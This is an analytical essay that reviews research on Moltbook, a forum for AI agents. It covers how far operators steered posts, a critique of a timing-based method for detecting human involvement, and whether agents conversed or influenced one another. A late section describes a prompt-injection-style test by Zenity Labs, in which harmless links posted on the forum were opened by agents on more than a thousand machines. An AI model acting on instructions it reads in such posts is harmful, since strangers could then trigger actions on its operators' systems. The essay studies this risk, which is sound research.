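Operators could also tell the model what to write about and leave the writing to it. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that posting appeared to result from explicit human direction for each interaction. This is too broad a claim about the whole site, because OpenClaw's heartbeat starts visits without a message from anyone, but it may well be accurate for many of the posts journalists were looking at.

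Some users steered their agents long before the agents posted. Fortune (2026) reports that users typically gave their agents simple personality traits to make them sound more distinct. *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, names "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on the forum. "They were instructed to have this behaviour," says Riegler, a Simula researcher. The names make that easy to believe, but only the agents' persona files and messages could confirm it. If Riegler is right, the operators needed to give the instruction only once and might never have seen the resulting posts.

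Moltbook itself steered every agent that read its skill file. The file told agents to come back regularly and suggested things to post, including "share something you helped your human with today" and "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Li searched for posts that echoed these suggestions and found 5,585, or 2.46 per cent of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the search relied on set phrases such as "tricky problem" and would miss posts that followed the suggestions in other words. The file's vocabulary spread further than its topics. The phrase "my human", which many readers found charming or sinister, comes straight from the file and appeared in 17.2 per cent of the material from before the shutdown.

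### Did the agents act alone 99 per cent of the time?

Schlicht told NBC News that agents on Moltbook act on their own about 99 per cent of the time. He may have meant that people rarely trigger individual visits, which is plausible. An agent following the skill file's schedule could visit up to six times a day without any message from its operator, and few operators would send instructions that often. But a visit that starts on a timer can still produce a post on a subject the operator or the platform suggested.

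Moltbook also had no way to measure the figure. Wiz found that the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person running a script. The 99 per cent is therefore a guess by the site's founder, who had an obvious interest in it. Li's study of posting times suggests far more human involvement.

There is decent evidence that Moltbook was not mostly a hoax written by people. Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that "there are genuinely a lot of agents there, genuinely, autonomously connecting with each other". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes an informal test by the blogger Scott Alexander, who connected his own agent to the forum and found that its posts read much like the others. The test involved only one agent, which a person had sent there, but it suggests that an agent could have written a typical Moltbook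 post itself.

GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* offers a way to reconcile the two impressions. It found that AI had generated most of the posts in its sample, but that the few human-written ones drew a disproportionate share of the conversation. The sample is small, and GPTZero relied on the kind of software it sells to detect AI-written text. A detector also can't show whether a person asked a model to write a post. If the finding holds, though, an ordinary post on Moltbook was probably written by AI, while the posts that people outside the forum saw were less likely to be.

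The Network Contagion Research Institute (NCRI), which studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 posts from the forum's first three days. According to Li, it concluded that attribution between human and AI authors was "fundamentally ambiguous" and that people could influence posts through several channels the platform's design could not block. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* likewise blames weak verification combined with poor key handling.

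The NCRI's judgement is sound for anyone who has only the public text, and it may be too mild for the first days, when strangers could edit posts. A single case might still be settled if the operator keeps and releases complete logs. Li objects that the institute treated the difficulty "as a conclusion rather than a challenge to be solved", and argues that the timing of an account's posts contains information that their text does not.

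## Can the timing of posts show whether an agent acted alone?

Li's method relies on the heartbeat timer and on Moltbook's original instruction to visit every four hours or more. If only the timer prompts an agent to post, its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. If a person keeps telling the agent to post, the posts should cluster while that person is at the keyboard and stop when they go to bed. An outsider could then use the timestamps alone to estimate how much a person was involved.

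Li measures how regularly an account posts by its coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.16, so the CoV is about 0.04. If another account's gaps are 0.2, 9, 1, 0.3 and 13.5 hours, the mean is similar, at 4.8 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.1, so the CoV is about 1.27. Li interprets a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, one above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything between as unclear. Posts made at completely random times have a CoV of about 1, so a CoV above roughly that value means the posts are more clustered than they would be by chance.

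Li's data consist of 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from Moltbook's first fourteen days. Li calculates the CoV from posts alone, because agents can reply to a mention at any time. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the minimum for classification, Li labelled 15.3 per cent autonomous, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent unclear.

### From accounts to "discussions"

The 54.8 per cent is 5,387 accounts, less than 10 per cent of those that wrote anything. It also can't be read as a share of posts, because the autonomous accounts posted about twice as often (a median of 11.3 posts a day against 5.0).

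Some later accounts of the 54.8% figure left out these qualifications. Creekside Notes' *Moltbook and the Illusion of AI Society* (2026) reports that "54.8% of discussions appear human-leaning" and concludes that it is "mostly the puppeteers talking". Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's remark that many viral comments came from "people posing as bots", which gave no percentage. Li's data don't support combining the two claims to conclude that humans posing as bots produced about 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. Even if irregular timing means that a person prompted an agent, the agent still wrote the post. Euronews (2026) was more careful with an earlier version of the study, reporting only that some posts did not come from "clearly fully autonomous accounts".

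*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) also reports an unrelated figure of 54.8 per cent, the share of posts that fell within the six busiest hours of the day.

### How an unattended agent can look human

A heartbeat starts visits, but an agent can visit without posting. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before, the number of visits from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a CoV of √(1−*p*), whatever the interval between visits. This is below the 0.5 cutoff for autonomous agents only when *p* is above 0.75, so an agent running without human intervention counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three visits out of four. If it posts on half of them, its CoV is about 0.71 and it falls into the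 unclear group.

That is a demanding standard for agents that may also comment or do nothing. But √(1−*p*) can't exceed 1, so over a long record, skipped visits alone can only make an unattended agent look unclear. If it falls in the human-influenced group, some other factor must be involved.

A change of schedule could make an agent's posting irregular even if its operator did nothing. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen-day period, the site cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. If an agent adopted the new interval and posted on every visit, it might have ten gaps of four hours followed by forty of half an hour. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of those gaps is about 1.2.

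The shutdown after Moltbook's security breach has an even larger effect. Nineteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 1.5, or about 2 if the long gap was 68 hours, the longer estimate. More posts would eventually lower the CoV, but even with the 44-hour gap, an agent posting every four hours would need nearly eighty ordinary gaps to get back below 1.0. That would take about thirteen days, longer than the study period excluding the closure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the closure would therefore count as human-influenced, while one that posted only every twelve hours might have a CoV near 0.5.

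It matters a lot whether Li removed that gap. The methods section describes discarding gaps shorter than one second, to exclude duplicate submissions, but mentions no correction for the closure. Li's published analysis code could show whether the gap was removed. The results also suggest that it may have remained. In two short windows that didn't contain the closure, the autonomous share was 47.9 per cent (3 to 6 February) and 39.3 per cent (7 to 10 February), compared with 15.3 per cent for the full period. The closure can't fully explain the difference, though, because the share was only 9.2 per cent for 30 January to 2 February.

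Short records cause errors in the other direction. If accounts post at completely random moments, about 35 per cent of those with three posts will have a CoV below 0.5 by chance, as will about 13 per cent of those with five. This affects comparisons between versions of the study. On 7 February Li classified 7,807 accounts with three or more posts and found 26.5 per cent autonomous and 36.8 per cent human-influenced. Five days later the figures were 15.3 and 54.8 per cent. Li attributes the change to leaving comments out of the calculation and to the longer observation period, but raising the minimum to five posts probably contributed. All three changes are reasonable, but the human-influenced share rose by 18 percentage points between versions, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how many accounts people were steering.

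An operator who schedules advertisements on a timer can give an account a CoV near zero. Li expects this only of "sophisticated operators", but ordinary computers come with a tool that can run a command every four hours. A long activity record, such as MJ Rathbun's 59 hours, also doesn't show who chose the subject of a post.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li could not check the classification directly because there was no set of accounts known to be prompted or known to be left alone. The main validation instead uses the shutdown. The old keys had been cancelled, so an operator had to reconnect each agent before it could post again. Operators actively prompting their agents would presumably do this at once, while the owner of an unattended agent might not notice for days. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared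 with 36.9 per cent overall.

The 36.9 per cent is out of date. It comes from Li's version of 7 February, where 2,877 of the 7,807 classified accounts were irregular. The later version reports 54.8 per cent for the whole dataset but repeats the old comparison, including the chi-square value of 551.76. With 54.8 per cent, the difference falls from about 51 percentage points to about 33. This is still rough, because the 87.7 per cent also appears unchanged from the earlier version and would need recalculating.

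A difference of 33 points would still be large, but the long gap could have produced it. An account that came back within six hours had probably been posting before the closure, so its record would include that gap, which raises its CoV. Accounts that posted only before the closure, or only well after it, have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than average even if none of their operators had ever prompted a post. Calculating the CoV separately for posts before and after the closure would remove this problem.

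Li also explains the restart in two incompatible ways. In the validation, Li says human-influenced agents returned first because somebody had to reconnect them. But Li attributes the 47.9 per cent autonomous share just after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents, which "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did. The second explanation is hard to accept because Moltbook had reset every key. And if either order of return would have supported the classification, the restart was a weak test of it.

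Three sources suggest that the site may have stayed partly open on 2 February. Li's data include comments from that date, Price and colleagues quote a post from the same day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around then. Agents that posted during the closure would have a shorter gap in their records, so the closure would distort their CoV less, but it would no longer be a clean experiment if some agents got around it.

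### Timing and content don't agree

If irregular timing reveals human involvement, accounts that post irregularly should also show other signs of it. Li scored posts for promotional language, phrases suggesting a completed task, and forced talk about being an AI, then tested whether irregular accounts scored differently and found that they did not. Cramer's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20). The ownership data gave the same value.

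Li takes this to mean that timing and content are independent, capturing separate dimensions of human influence. That is possible, since one operator may order advertisements on a timer while another asks for philosophy at irregular times. But the 7 February version had found weak associations in the expected direction. For example, the share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3 per cent among the most regular posters to 28.5 per cent among the least regular (Cramer's V = 0.11). Li presented that agreement as validation of the CoV, so its disappearance should count as evidence against the measure.

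However, I would treat the result as a failed confirmation rather than a refutation, because the content score is a crude measure of prompting and can fail to match even a good one. Li accepts that the validation therefore has to come mainly from the shutdown.

Li also grouped posts by meaning and found that accounts with irregular timing dominated the spam groups. One group was 118 identical posts beginning "Karma for Karma", all from very irregular accounts. Timing therefore has some relation to what accounts post, but a script that sends the same text in bursts would produce the same pattern as a person who keeps prompting an agent.

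### Who started the six viral themes?

Li's most widely noticed claim is that none of Moltbook's viral themes came from a clearly autonomous agent. To trace each theme, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post or comment containing one, and looked up its author's CoV. Li then compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in prevalence after the restart | Li's verdict |
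|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

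Only four of the six first authors had a timing classification, too few to support the claim. Autonomous accounts made up 15.3 per cent of those classified. Four accounts drawn at random from the classified group would have about a 51 per cent chance of including no autonomous accounts, and about a 39 per cent chance of including at least three irregular ones. The result is roughly what we would expect if timing had nothing to do with who starts a viral theme.

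A CoV also describes an account's whole posting record, while the claim concerns one post. An operator who prompted an agent repeatedly in February may have left it alone on 29 January. The keyword search also counts "awareness" and "existence" as references to consciousness, and its earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. That post may not be where Moltbook's talk of consciousness began. Li considers the post more consistent with careful human composition, but current language models write such posts easily.

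The verdict on hostility to humans depends entirely on the theme's fall from 0.43 per cent of posts to 0.06 per cent. Li reasons that it faded because the people promoting it didn't reconnect. But forum topics lose popularity anyway, and the population changed, with 37,130 new authors arriving after the initial period. Use of "my human" also fell nearly fourfold, and Li attributes that to disruption of the platform's own suggestions. So a large fall doesn't by itself show that people had been sustaining a theme.

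There is better evidence about some of the famous screenshots. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, found that several of them traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Stewart examined particular posts, and so could establish something about each one.

### Four accounts that commented together

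Timing is much more useful for showing that accounts are connected than for showing whether an agent acted alone. EnronEnjoyer and three other accounts very likely shared a script. Their comments appeared together on 877 posts, and 75.6 per cent of the gaps between those comments were under a minute.

Li also sees a strategy in which posts they chose. Between 97 and 99 per cent of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60 per cent for other commenters. They commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for others. They may have been seeking visibility, but a script that worked through the newest posts would produce the same pattern, because new posts haven't had time to collect upvotes.

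The four accounts' share of "32 per cent of all comments" refers to the 405,707 comments Li had collected for the initial period. Li puts the number posted on Moltbook by 10 February at 3.86 million. The accounts' 131,399 comments still make them a large operation, but are only about 3.4 per cent of that total.

### Later tests and other methods

Fast scripts like these count against the idea that irregular timing means human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of their 40 days of data. Ninety-nine had a CoV well above 0.7, their threshold for irregular timing, but their median gaps between actions were under four minutes. The busiest account carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These accounts are plainly automated, but their timing is highly irregular because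 they work in bursts separated by long pauses. The study isn't a direct replication of Li's, because it includes comments and selects for heavy activity.

Outside Moltbook, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports similar variety in timing among six AI agents that browse the web. Claude's requests were fast and consistent, Gemini's were slow and even, and ChatGPT's intervals varied most. The study attributes these patterns mainly to the design of each agent system. It then examines more stable clues, such as the details a program reveals when it opens an encrypted connection. These clues might identify the software behind a post, but only the website can see them, and they don't reveal the operator's instructions.

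A different statistic might reduce the effect of a single long gap. *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) proposes a measure based on quantiles, the values below which given shares of the gaps fall. One extreme gap usually changes quantiles less than it changes a standard deviation. This measure wouldn't help with skipped visits or scheduled prompts, where the timing is measured correctly but the inference from it is wrong.

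The time of day is another clue. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, shows a modest rise in posting between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC and suggests that operators were starting sessions during their own daytime. The rise would fit operators prompting their agents, but it would also fit owners closing their laptops at night, which stops the heartbeat without anyone influencing a post.

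Other researchers examine a post's text instead of its timing, as GPTZero did with its detector. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* relied mainly on a language model's judgement to classify the 1,000 most popular posts, and concluded that people wrote most of them. Neither method can identify a post that a person prompted an agent to write.

In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 agents to their owners' X accounts and compared the two on 43 features of topic, values, mood and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents had no public bio. The researchers think agents pick up these traits from conversations and files during everyday use. If so, an owner can influence what an agent posts without asking for a post, and no measure of timing would detect that influence.

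*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that public data can never show whether an agent acted alone in writing a single post. An operator could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that style, at about that time, and the text and timestamp would be the same as if the agent had written it unprompted. The paper allows one partial exception, when an agent reacts to an unexpected event too quickly for a person to have typed an instruction. Even then, the operator may have left a standing instruction to comment on any news of that kind.

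By this argument, timing can't show with certainty whether an agent acted alone, but it could still change the odds. Li rightly recommends measuring by how much through controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people have prompted. Researchers could run a few hundred OpenClaw agents on a forum for two weeks, leave half of them alone, prompt the others at random moments, and count how many in each group fall below 0.5 and above 1.0.

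## Did the agents on Moltbook converse and influence one another?

Other agents may influence what an agent writes even when its operator gives it no help. On Moltbook, this influence is easier to study than the operator's because agents' replies to one another are public and operators' messages are private.

People who call Moltbook a society may be making any of three claims. One is that its reply network has the same statistical shape as a human network, which is largely true but shows very little. Another is that the agents hold conversations, in which one account answers another and gets an answer back, but this is mostly false. The third, which matters most for safety, is that agents change what they write or do because of what others post. The evidence for this is mixed. The subjects agents wrote about hardly changed, but some agents did what a stranger asked in a post.

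### A network shaped like a human one

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Holtz drew a link from each agent to every agent it had replied to. The resulting network has two familiar features, heavy-tailed activity and short paths. A few accounts write a lot and most write very little. The median agent replied to one other agent, while the average was 11.7. On average, 2.91 links separate two agents, slightly fewer than separated two Facebook users in the early 2010s.

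The resemblance to human platforms continued after the launch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by Garcia and colleagues, covers eight months, in which comments per post are also heavy-tailed. A ten-hour-old post gains new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, close to the pattern on Twitter. These results exclude 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. Those posts were under 1 per cent of the total but held about half of all the stored comments.

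Neither feature requires any social tie between agents. A visiting agent fetches a ranked list of posts and comments on one near the top. Comments and votes can keep a post near the top, where the next visitors find it, so a small early lead can become very large. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied a different group of agents, which wrote on a public wiki, and got heavy tails from a model in which agents just copy what they are shown. Differences in setup add to the effect, since an agent on a 30-minute timer visits 48 times as often as one on a daily timer.

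Short paths between agents can also arise without conversation. If 1,000 agents all comment on one post and never reply to each other, any two of them are two links apart, through the post's author. Holtz's network is more complex than that, but each agent in it has about 21 partners on average. A random network of 5,981 agents with that many links each would have an average path length of roughly ln 5,981 ÷ ln 21, or about 2.9, which is almost exactly what Holtz measured.

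Holtz found that, for an average agent, 47 per cent of the possible pairs among its partners were linked, against well under 1 per cent in a random network. But busy accounts can produce this clustering even when agents haven't formed groups of friends. If an agent's only two partners are prolific accounts that once replied to each other, the agent scores 100 per cent. A measure that gives such quiet agents much less weight comes out at 4.3 per cent. Holtz therefore treats the network's overall shape as uninformative about whether the agents were socialising, and looks to replies instead.

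In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) draw the bolder conclusion, from a smaller sample of 3,050 posts, that information can travel efficiently between any two agents. They base this on an average path of 3.44 links. But the density and average number of links they report imply a network of about 380 agents, which breaks into 366 "strongly connected components", groups whose members can all reach one another when the links are followed in their proper direction. With almost as many groups as agents, hardly any two agents could have passed a message both ways. Even where a path exists, its length doesn't show that anything travelled along it.

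The relationship between upvotes and comments does look different from that in human discussions. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Garcia and colleagues rule out several explanations, including hidden downvotes and the author's reputation, and leave the cause open. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* suggests a mundane possible cause. Agents repeatedly fetch the same popular posts and can comment each time, but a second upvote from the same agent cancels the first.

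### Many comments, few conversations

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1,312,238 posts from the 40 days to 9 March and found 519,297 threads with at least one comment. In 85.6 per cent of these threads, which the study calls flat, every comment answers the original post rather than another comment. In 91.4 per cent of the threads, the author of the post never commented. The abstract reports this as "91.4% of post authors never return to their own threads", but the figure is a share of threads, so an author who never commented in a hundred of their own threads counts a hundred times. For comparison, Reddit authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads, so most threads there also have no comments from their author.

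Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1,151,825 links from one agent to another. Reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways, was 3.3 per cent, or 37,710 links between 18,855 pairs of agents. They compare this with 22 to 60 per cent on human sites. That range is only a rough guide, because the 22 per cent measures who follows whom on Twitter rather than who replies to whom. Reciprocity does still seem to be lower on Moltbook. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Williams and Ferdinand, 2026) also found it to be far lower there than on Reddit and Bluesky.

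Agents seldom returned to threads they had started, possibly because Moltbook's instructions did not tell them to, though adding that instruction had no visible effect. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents followed on each visit had no step for looking at replies to their own posts. An agent that did only what the checklist said would not look for them, and the newest posts it fetched would seldom include its own from four hours earlier. The site then made answering such replies the top priority. In the four days of data after the change, authors took part in 12.7 per cent of their threads, compared with 13.1 per cent before.

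Zerhoudi and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the authors' absence. They attribute it to the missing step, but also to the models themselves, because it persisted when the instructions changed. Four days is too short a period to tell which explanation is right. Garcia and colleagues have published data that run to October, which would show whether authors started returning later in the spring.

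The study also tested whether comments were related to the posts they answered. A classifier labelled 64.6 per cent of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post and only 0.01 per cent as disagreeing with it. The classifier was trained on public debates and human social media, so the near-total absence of disagreement may mean that the agents are very agreeable or that the classifier misses the ways they disagree. Comparing its labels with a few hundred assigned by hand would show which.

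A second measure, the overlap in vocabulary between a comment and its post, came to 3.2 per cent. This low score is weak evidence that comments ignored their posts, because the measure divides the shared words by all the different words in both texts. A comment with 20 different words on a post with 150 could not score above about 13 per cent even if it took every word from the post, and a useful reply often adds new words. The repetition in Holtz's data is more informative, with 34.1 per cent of messages exactly duplicating others and seven templates accounting for 16.1 per cent of everything written.

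### What a reply within 55 seconds means

Among the posts that received a comment, half had their first one within 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret this as evidence of automated responders that are always on. But agents running on ordinary timers could produce the same figure without any of them watching for new posts.

Suppose 5,000 agents each wake every four hours, at unrelated times. About 21 agents then visit every minute. If one visit in 28 leads to a comment on a particular new post, half of such posts will get one within about 55 seconds. If the agents woke every 30 minutes instead, about 167 would visit every minute, and one visit in 220 would have to lead to a comment for the same result. Five thousand is a modest assumption, since more than 15,000 agents a day were active in early February.

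By the same arithmetic, a tenth of these posts should get a comment within about eight seconds, and the study measured six. The prediction is less accurate for slower comments. Random visits at that rate would bring 98 per cent of first comments within five minutes, but only 80.6 per cent came that quickly, and 7.5 per cent took more than a day. The way the feed works may explain some of the delay. Zenity Labs found that at the busiest times, a new post dropped off the list of the 15 newest within a minute. After that, only the rare visitor who looked further would see it.

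Some accounts had gaps of only a fraction of a second, so some fast comments certainly came from scripts. But we can't tell how many from the median wait, because it depends on how many agents visit as well as how each one behaves.

### Why the studies disagree

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses a fourth dataset, which runs from the launch to 8 February. The four studies seem to describe different forums.

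| | Holtz | Li, Li and Zhou | Zerhoudi and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 27 to 31 January | Launch to 8 February | 27 January to 9 March | 27 January to 6 October |
| Posts | 13,875 | 290,251 | 1,312,238 | 4,189,979 |
| Posts with a comment | 94.6% | 81% | 40.4% | About 44% |
| Reciprocity | 19.7% | – | 3.3% | – |
| Depth of threads | 6.5% of comments got a reply | – | 85.6% of threads were flat | 13.2% of threads with 25 to 99 comments were flat |

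The share of posts that got a comment varied mostly by date. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits, and posts then increased faster than comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1 per cent in the week before the change to 32.0 per cent in the week after.

The kind of post also changed. I calculate from their figures that about 41 per cent of the posts in their data were software-readable commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens, which nobody would expect to start a conversation. If none of these commands drew a comment, about 68 per cent of the remaining posts did.

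Thread size explains most of the conflict over depth. A thread with a single comment is flat by definition, and the median thread in the 40-day data had only two commenters. Holtz found that 6.5 per cent of comments got a reply. If every comment had that chance, 87 per cent of threads with two comments would be flat, but only 19 per cent of those with 25 comments and 3 per cent of those with 50. So one low reply rate can produce both the 85.6 per cent and the 13.2 per cent. Garcia and colleagues also found that the deepest chain in these larger threads had a median of three comments, and that threads got wider as they grew without getting much deeper, so the lower figure is not evidence of long exchanges.

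The reciprocity figures are harder to reconcile. Between Holtz's data and the 40-day data, the number of links grew about 16-fold, but the number of mutual pairs grew less than threefold. When there are more accounts, an agent is less likely to meet the same one again. Accounts that comment in bulk also add many one-way links. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, EnronEnjoyer wrote 166,624 comments and received 3,021.

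Gaps in the data may have lowered the later figure of 3.3 per cent too. Zerhoudi and colleagues captured only some of the nested comments in large threads, and an author's replies to commenters are nested comments. Threads with 100 or more comments make up under 1 per cent of posts but hold about 62 per cent of comments, according to Garcia and colleagues. The share of flat threads should therefore be fairly reliable, and the 3.3 per cent less so.

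Even that figure is far above what random pairing would give in a network of this size, which is under 0.01 per cent. It doesn't show that agents formed friendships, because those that write a lot at the same hours will often encounter each other, but "no reciprocity" would overstate the finding.

### Did agents change after contact with others?

Li, Li and Zhou asked whether agents undergo socialisation, which they define as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond the drift that would happen anyway. To measure change, they used a language model that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. They could then average the lists for a set of posts and calculate how far the average moved.

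If agents were absorbing the forum's culture, their posts should move towards the forum's average. For every agent with at least ten posts, the researchers compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half. Most agents' posts had moved only modestly, in no common direction, and were as likely to have moved away from the average as towards it. The agents that posted most moved least. The researchers acknowledge that some of this difference is expected, because an average of five posts varies more than an average of fifty.

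Next they looked at approval. They divided each agent's posts into runs of ten and picked out the three with the highest net votes and the three with the lowest. They then calculated

net progress = (increase in distance from the low-scoring posts) − (increase in distance from the high-scoring posts),

where the increase is the change from the current ten posts to the next ten. An agent that learns from votes should have a positive score. The scores centred on zero and looked almost the same after the researchers had shuffled the votes at random.

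That is good evidence that votes did not steer agents, but it does not show that agents would ignore approval if they noticed it. In the 40-day data, 53.9 per cent of posts had no upvotes, so many runs of ten must have contained ties, and the top three in those runs would be partly arbitrary. Moltbook's checklist also did not include reviewing how earlier posts had done.

The most direct test of influence was whether an agent's posts became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it. For each comment, the researchers compared about 20 of the agent's earlier posts and 20 of its later ones with the post it had commented on. As a control, they repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Again the changes in similarity centred on zero and largely overlapped with the control, a result the paper calls "interaction without influence".

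The design can miss a strong but brief effect. An agent that posts every four hours needs more than three days to write 20 posts. If a comment raised the similarity of only the next post by 0.2, the average over 20 posts would rise by just 0.01. The agent may also have read the random control post in its feed without commenting on it, in which case the comparison measures only what commenting adds to reading. Still, the result makes it unlikely that commenting pulled agents' writing lastingly towards other agents' subjects.

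The researchers also looked for recognised leaders. A handful of accounts dominated each day's network, but they changed from day to day. The researchers then put up 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, five got comments that named any user or post, and only one got valid recommendations, which didn't agree with one another.

We can learn little from the 30 unanswered posts, because a third of the posts got a comment, which is about the normal rate for Moltbook after 5 February. The invalid references are more interesting because they suggest that agents tended to make up an answer when asked about the forum's notable figures, whereas a person would name someone they had seen.

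*MoltGraph* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that comments often trigger rapid action by other agents. In the crab-rave community, comments by each of three accounts were followed by comments from other agents on the same post in 97.32 per cent of cases. But the later comments may have been responses to the post rather than to the earlier comment. They also took between 26 and 146 minutes on average to arrive, and a busy post would attract new comments in that time anyway. All three accounts have the same percentage to two decimal places, which suggests that they were commenting on the same posts. A fairer test would compare these posts with similar ones on which those accounts did not comment.

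### Posts that tell agents what to do

An agent can keep writing about its usual subjects and still carry out an instruction it finds in a post, which would matter more for safety than any drift in its interests. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Manik and Wang examined 39,026 posts and found what they call action-inducing language in 18.4 per cent of them. The category describes wording, so it could presumably include a sensible tip about backing up files as well as a malicious instruction.

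Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 2,494,810 posts and comments into categories more closely tied to harm, based on similarity to human-labelled examples. They put 7.2 per cent in a "malicious" group, which covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse, and another 17.3 per cent in a "manipulative" group, which includes appeals to fear and demands for obedience.

None of these figures measures prompt injection, which is aimed at agents and can look like polite, ordinary advice. A scam may be aimed at human readers instead. The counts also don't show how many agents obeyed.

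Manik and Wang found few toxic responses and took this as a sign that agents regulate one another. The votes don't support that idea, since the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. But agents hardly ever downvoted anything, so the votes are also poor evidence that agents approved of this content.

The links that Zenity Labs posted to gauge the forum's size also directly tested whether agents would do what a post told them to do. The links were harmless and led to a server that Zenity controlled. In less than a week, the server logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, 468 of them in the United States.

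This is strong evidence that software running in many places was reading Moltbook and acting on what it read. It also shows that a stranger could trigger an action on other people's machines with only a forum post. A dishonest stranger could have asked for something worse, though we can't tell from a harmless visit how many agents would have complied.

The number of agents is less certain. Several agents can share an address, and one agent can use several addresses. Researchers were also collecting Moltbook's posts with their own programs, and any program that opened links could have added to the total, as could a curious person. Zenity Labs reports over 1,000 agents in one place and "hundreds" in another. It considers its count a lower bound because each post was visible only briefly.

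A visit also doesn't show why an agent opened the link. Opening links is routine for an agent with a web browser, and its operator may have allowed it to follow them freely. The server recorded the agents that visited but not those that read the post and didn't open the link, so nobody can calculate what share of readers complied.

The visits are compatible with the null results of Li, Li and Zhou, because an agent can open a link and then return to its usual subjects. Moltbook's instructions seem to have had larger effects than anything other agents posted. Around 1 March, Moltbook instructed agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent, from 33,868 to 17,616, though again the data cover only four days after the change.

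The evidence for other apparent successes is weaker. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion in its main community on 14 February, the number of such posts there fell by 83 per cent. But their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, because the number of other posts fell almost as much.

Zenity Labs also noticed some accounts publishing their own variations of its posts. That is influence on what agents write, at least for one post, and an average over the next twenty posts could easily hide it. We would need the agents' logs to tell whether the models picked up the idea while reading or their operators told them to copy it.

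## What do agents' posts about consciousness, religion and revolt show?

In Moltbook's first week, agents wrote about their own nature more than about anything else. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li and colleagues grouped 106,136 English-language posts by title and put 30.9 per cent of them under consciousness and identity. The share is approximate because the study's six themes add up to 100 per cent, so even posts that fitted none of them were counted under one. The posts were also calmer than the famous screenshots suggest. Software that rates emotion in text found fear in 2 per cent of these posts and sadness in 0.2 per cent, though it might well rate a flat sentence about losing one's memory as neutral.

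A reader can take such a post in at least five ways. They overlap, but each predicts something that an investigator could look for.

| Reading | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Report of an inner state | The claim survives a change of persona file and thread, and matches something measurable inside the model |
| Statement of intent | The agent later does what it announced, outside the thread as well |
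| Role-play | The claim changes when the persona file or the thread changes |
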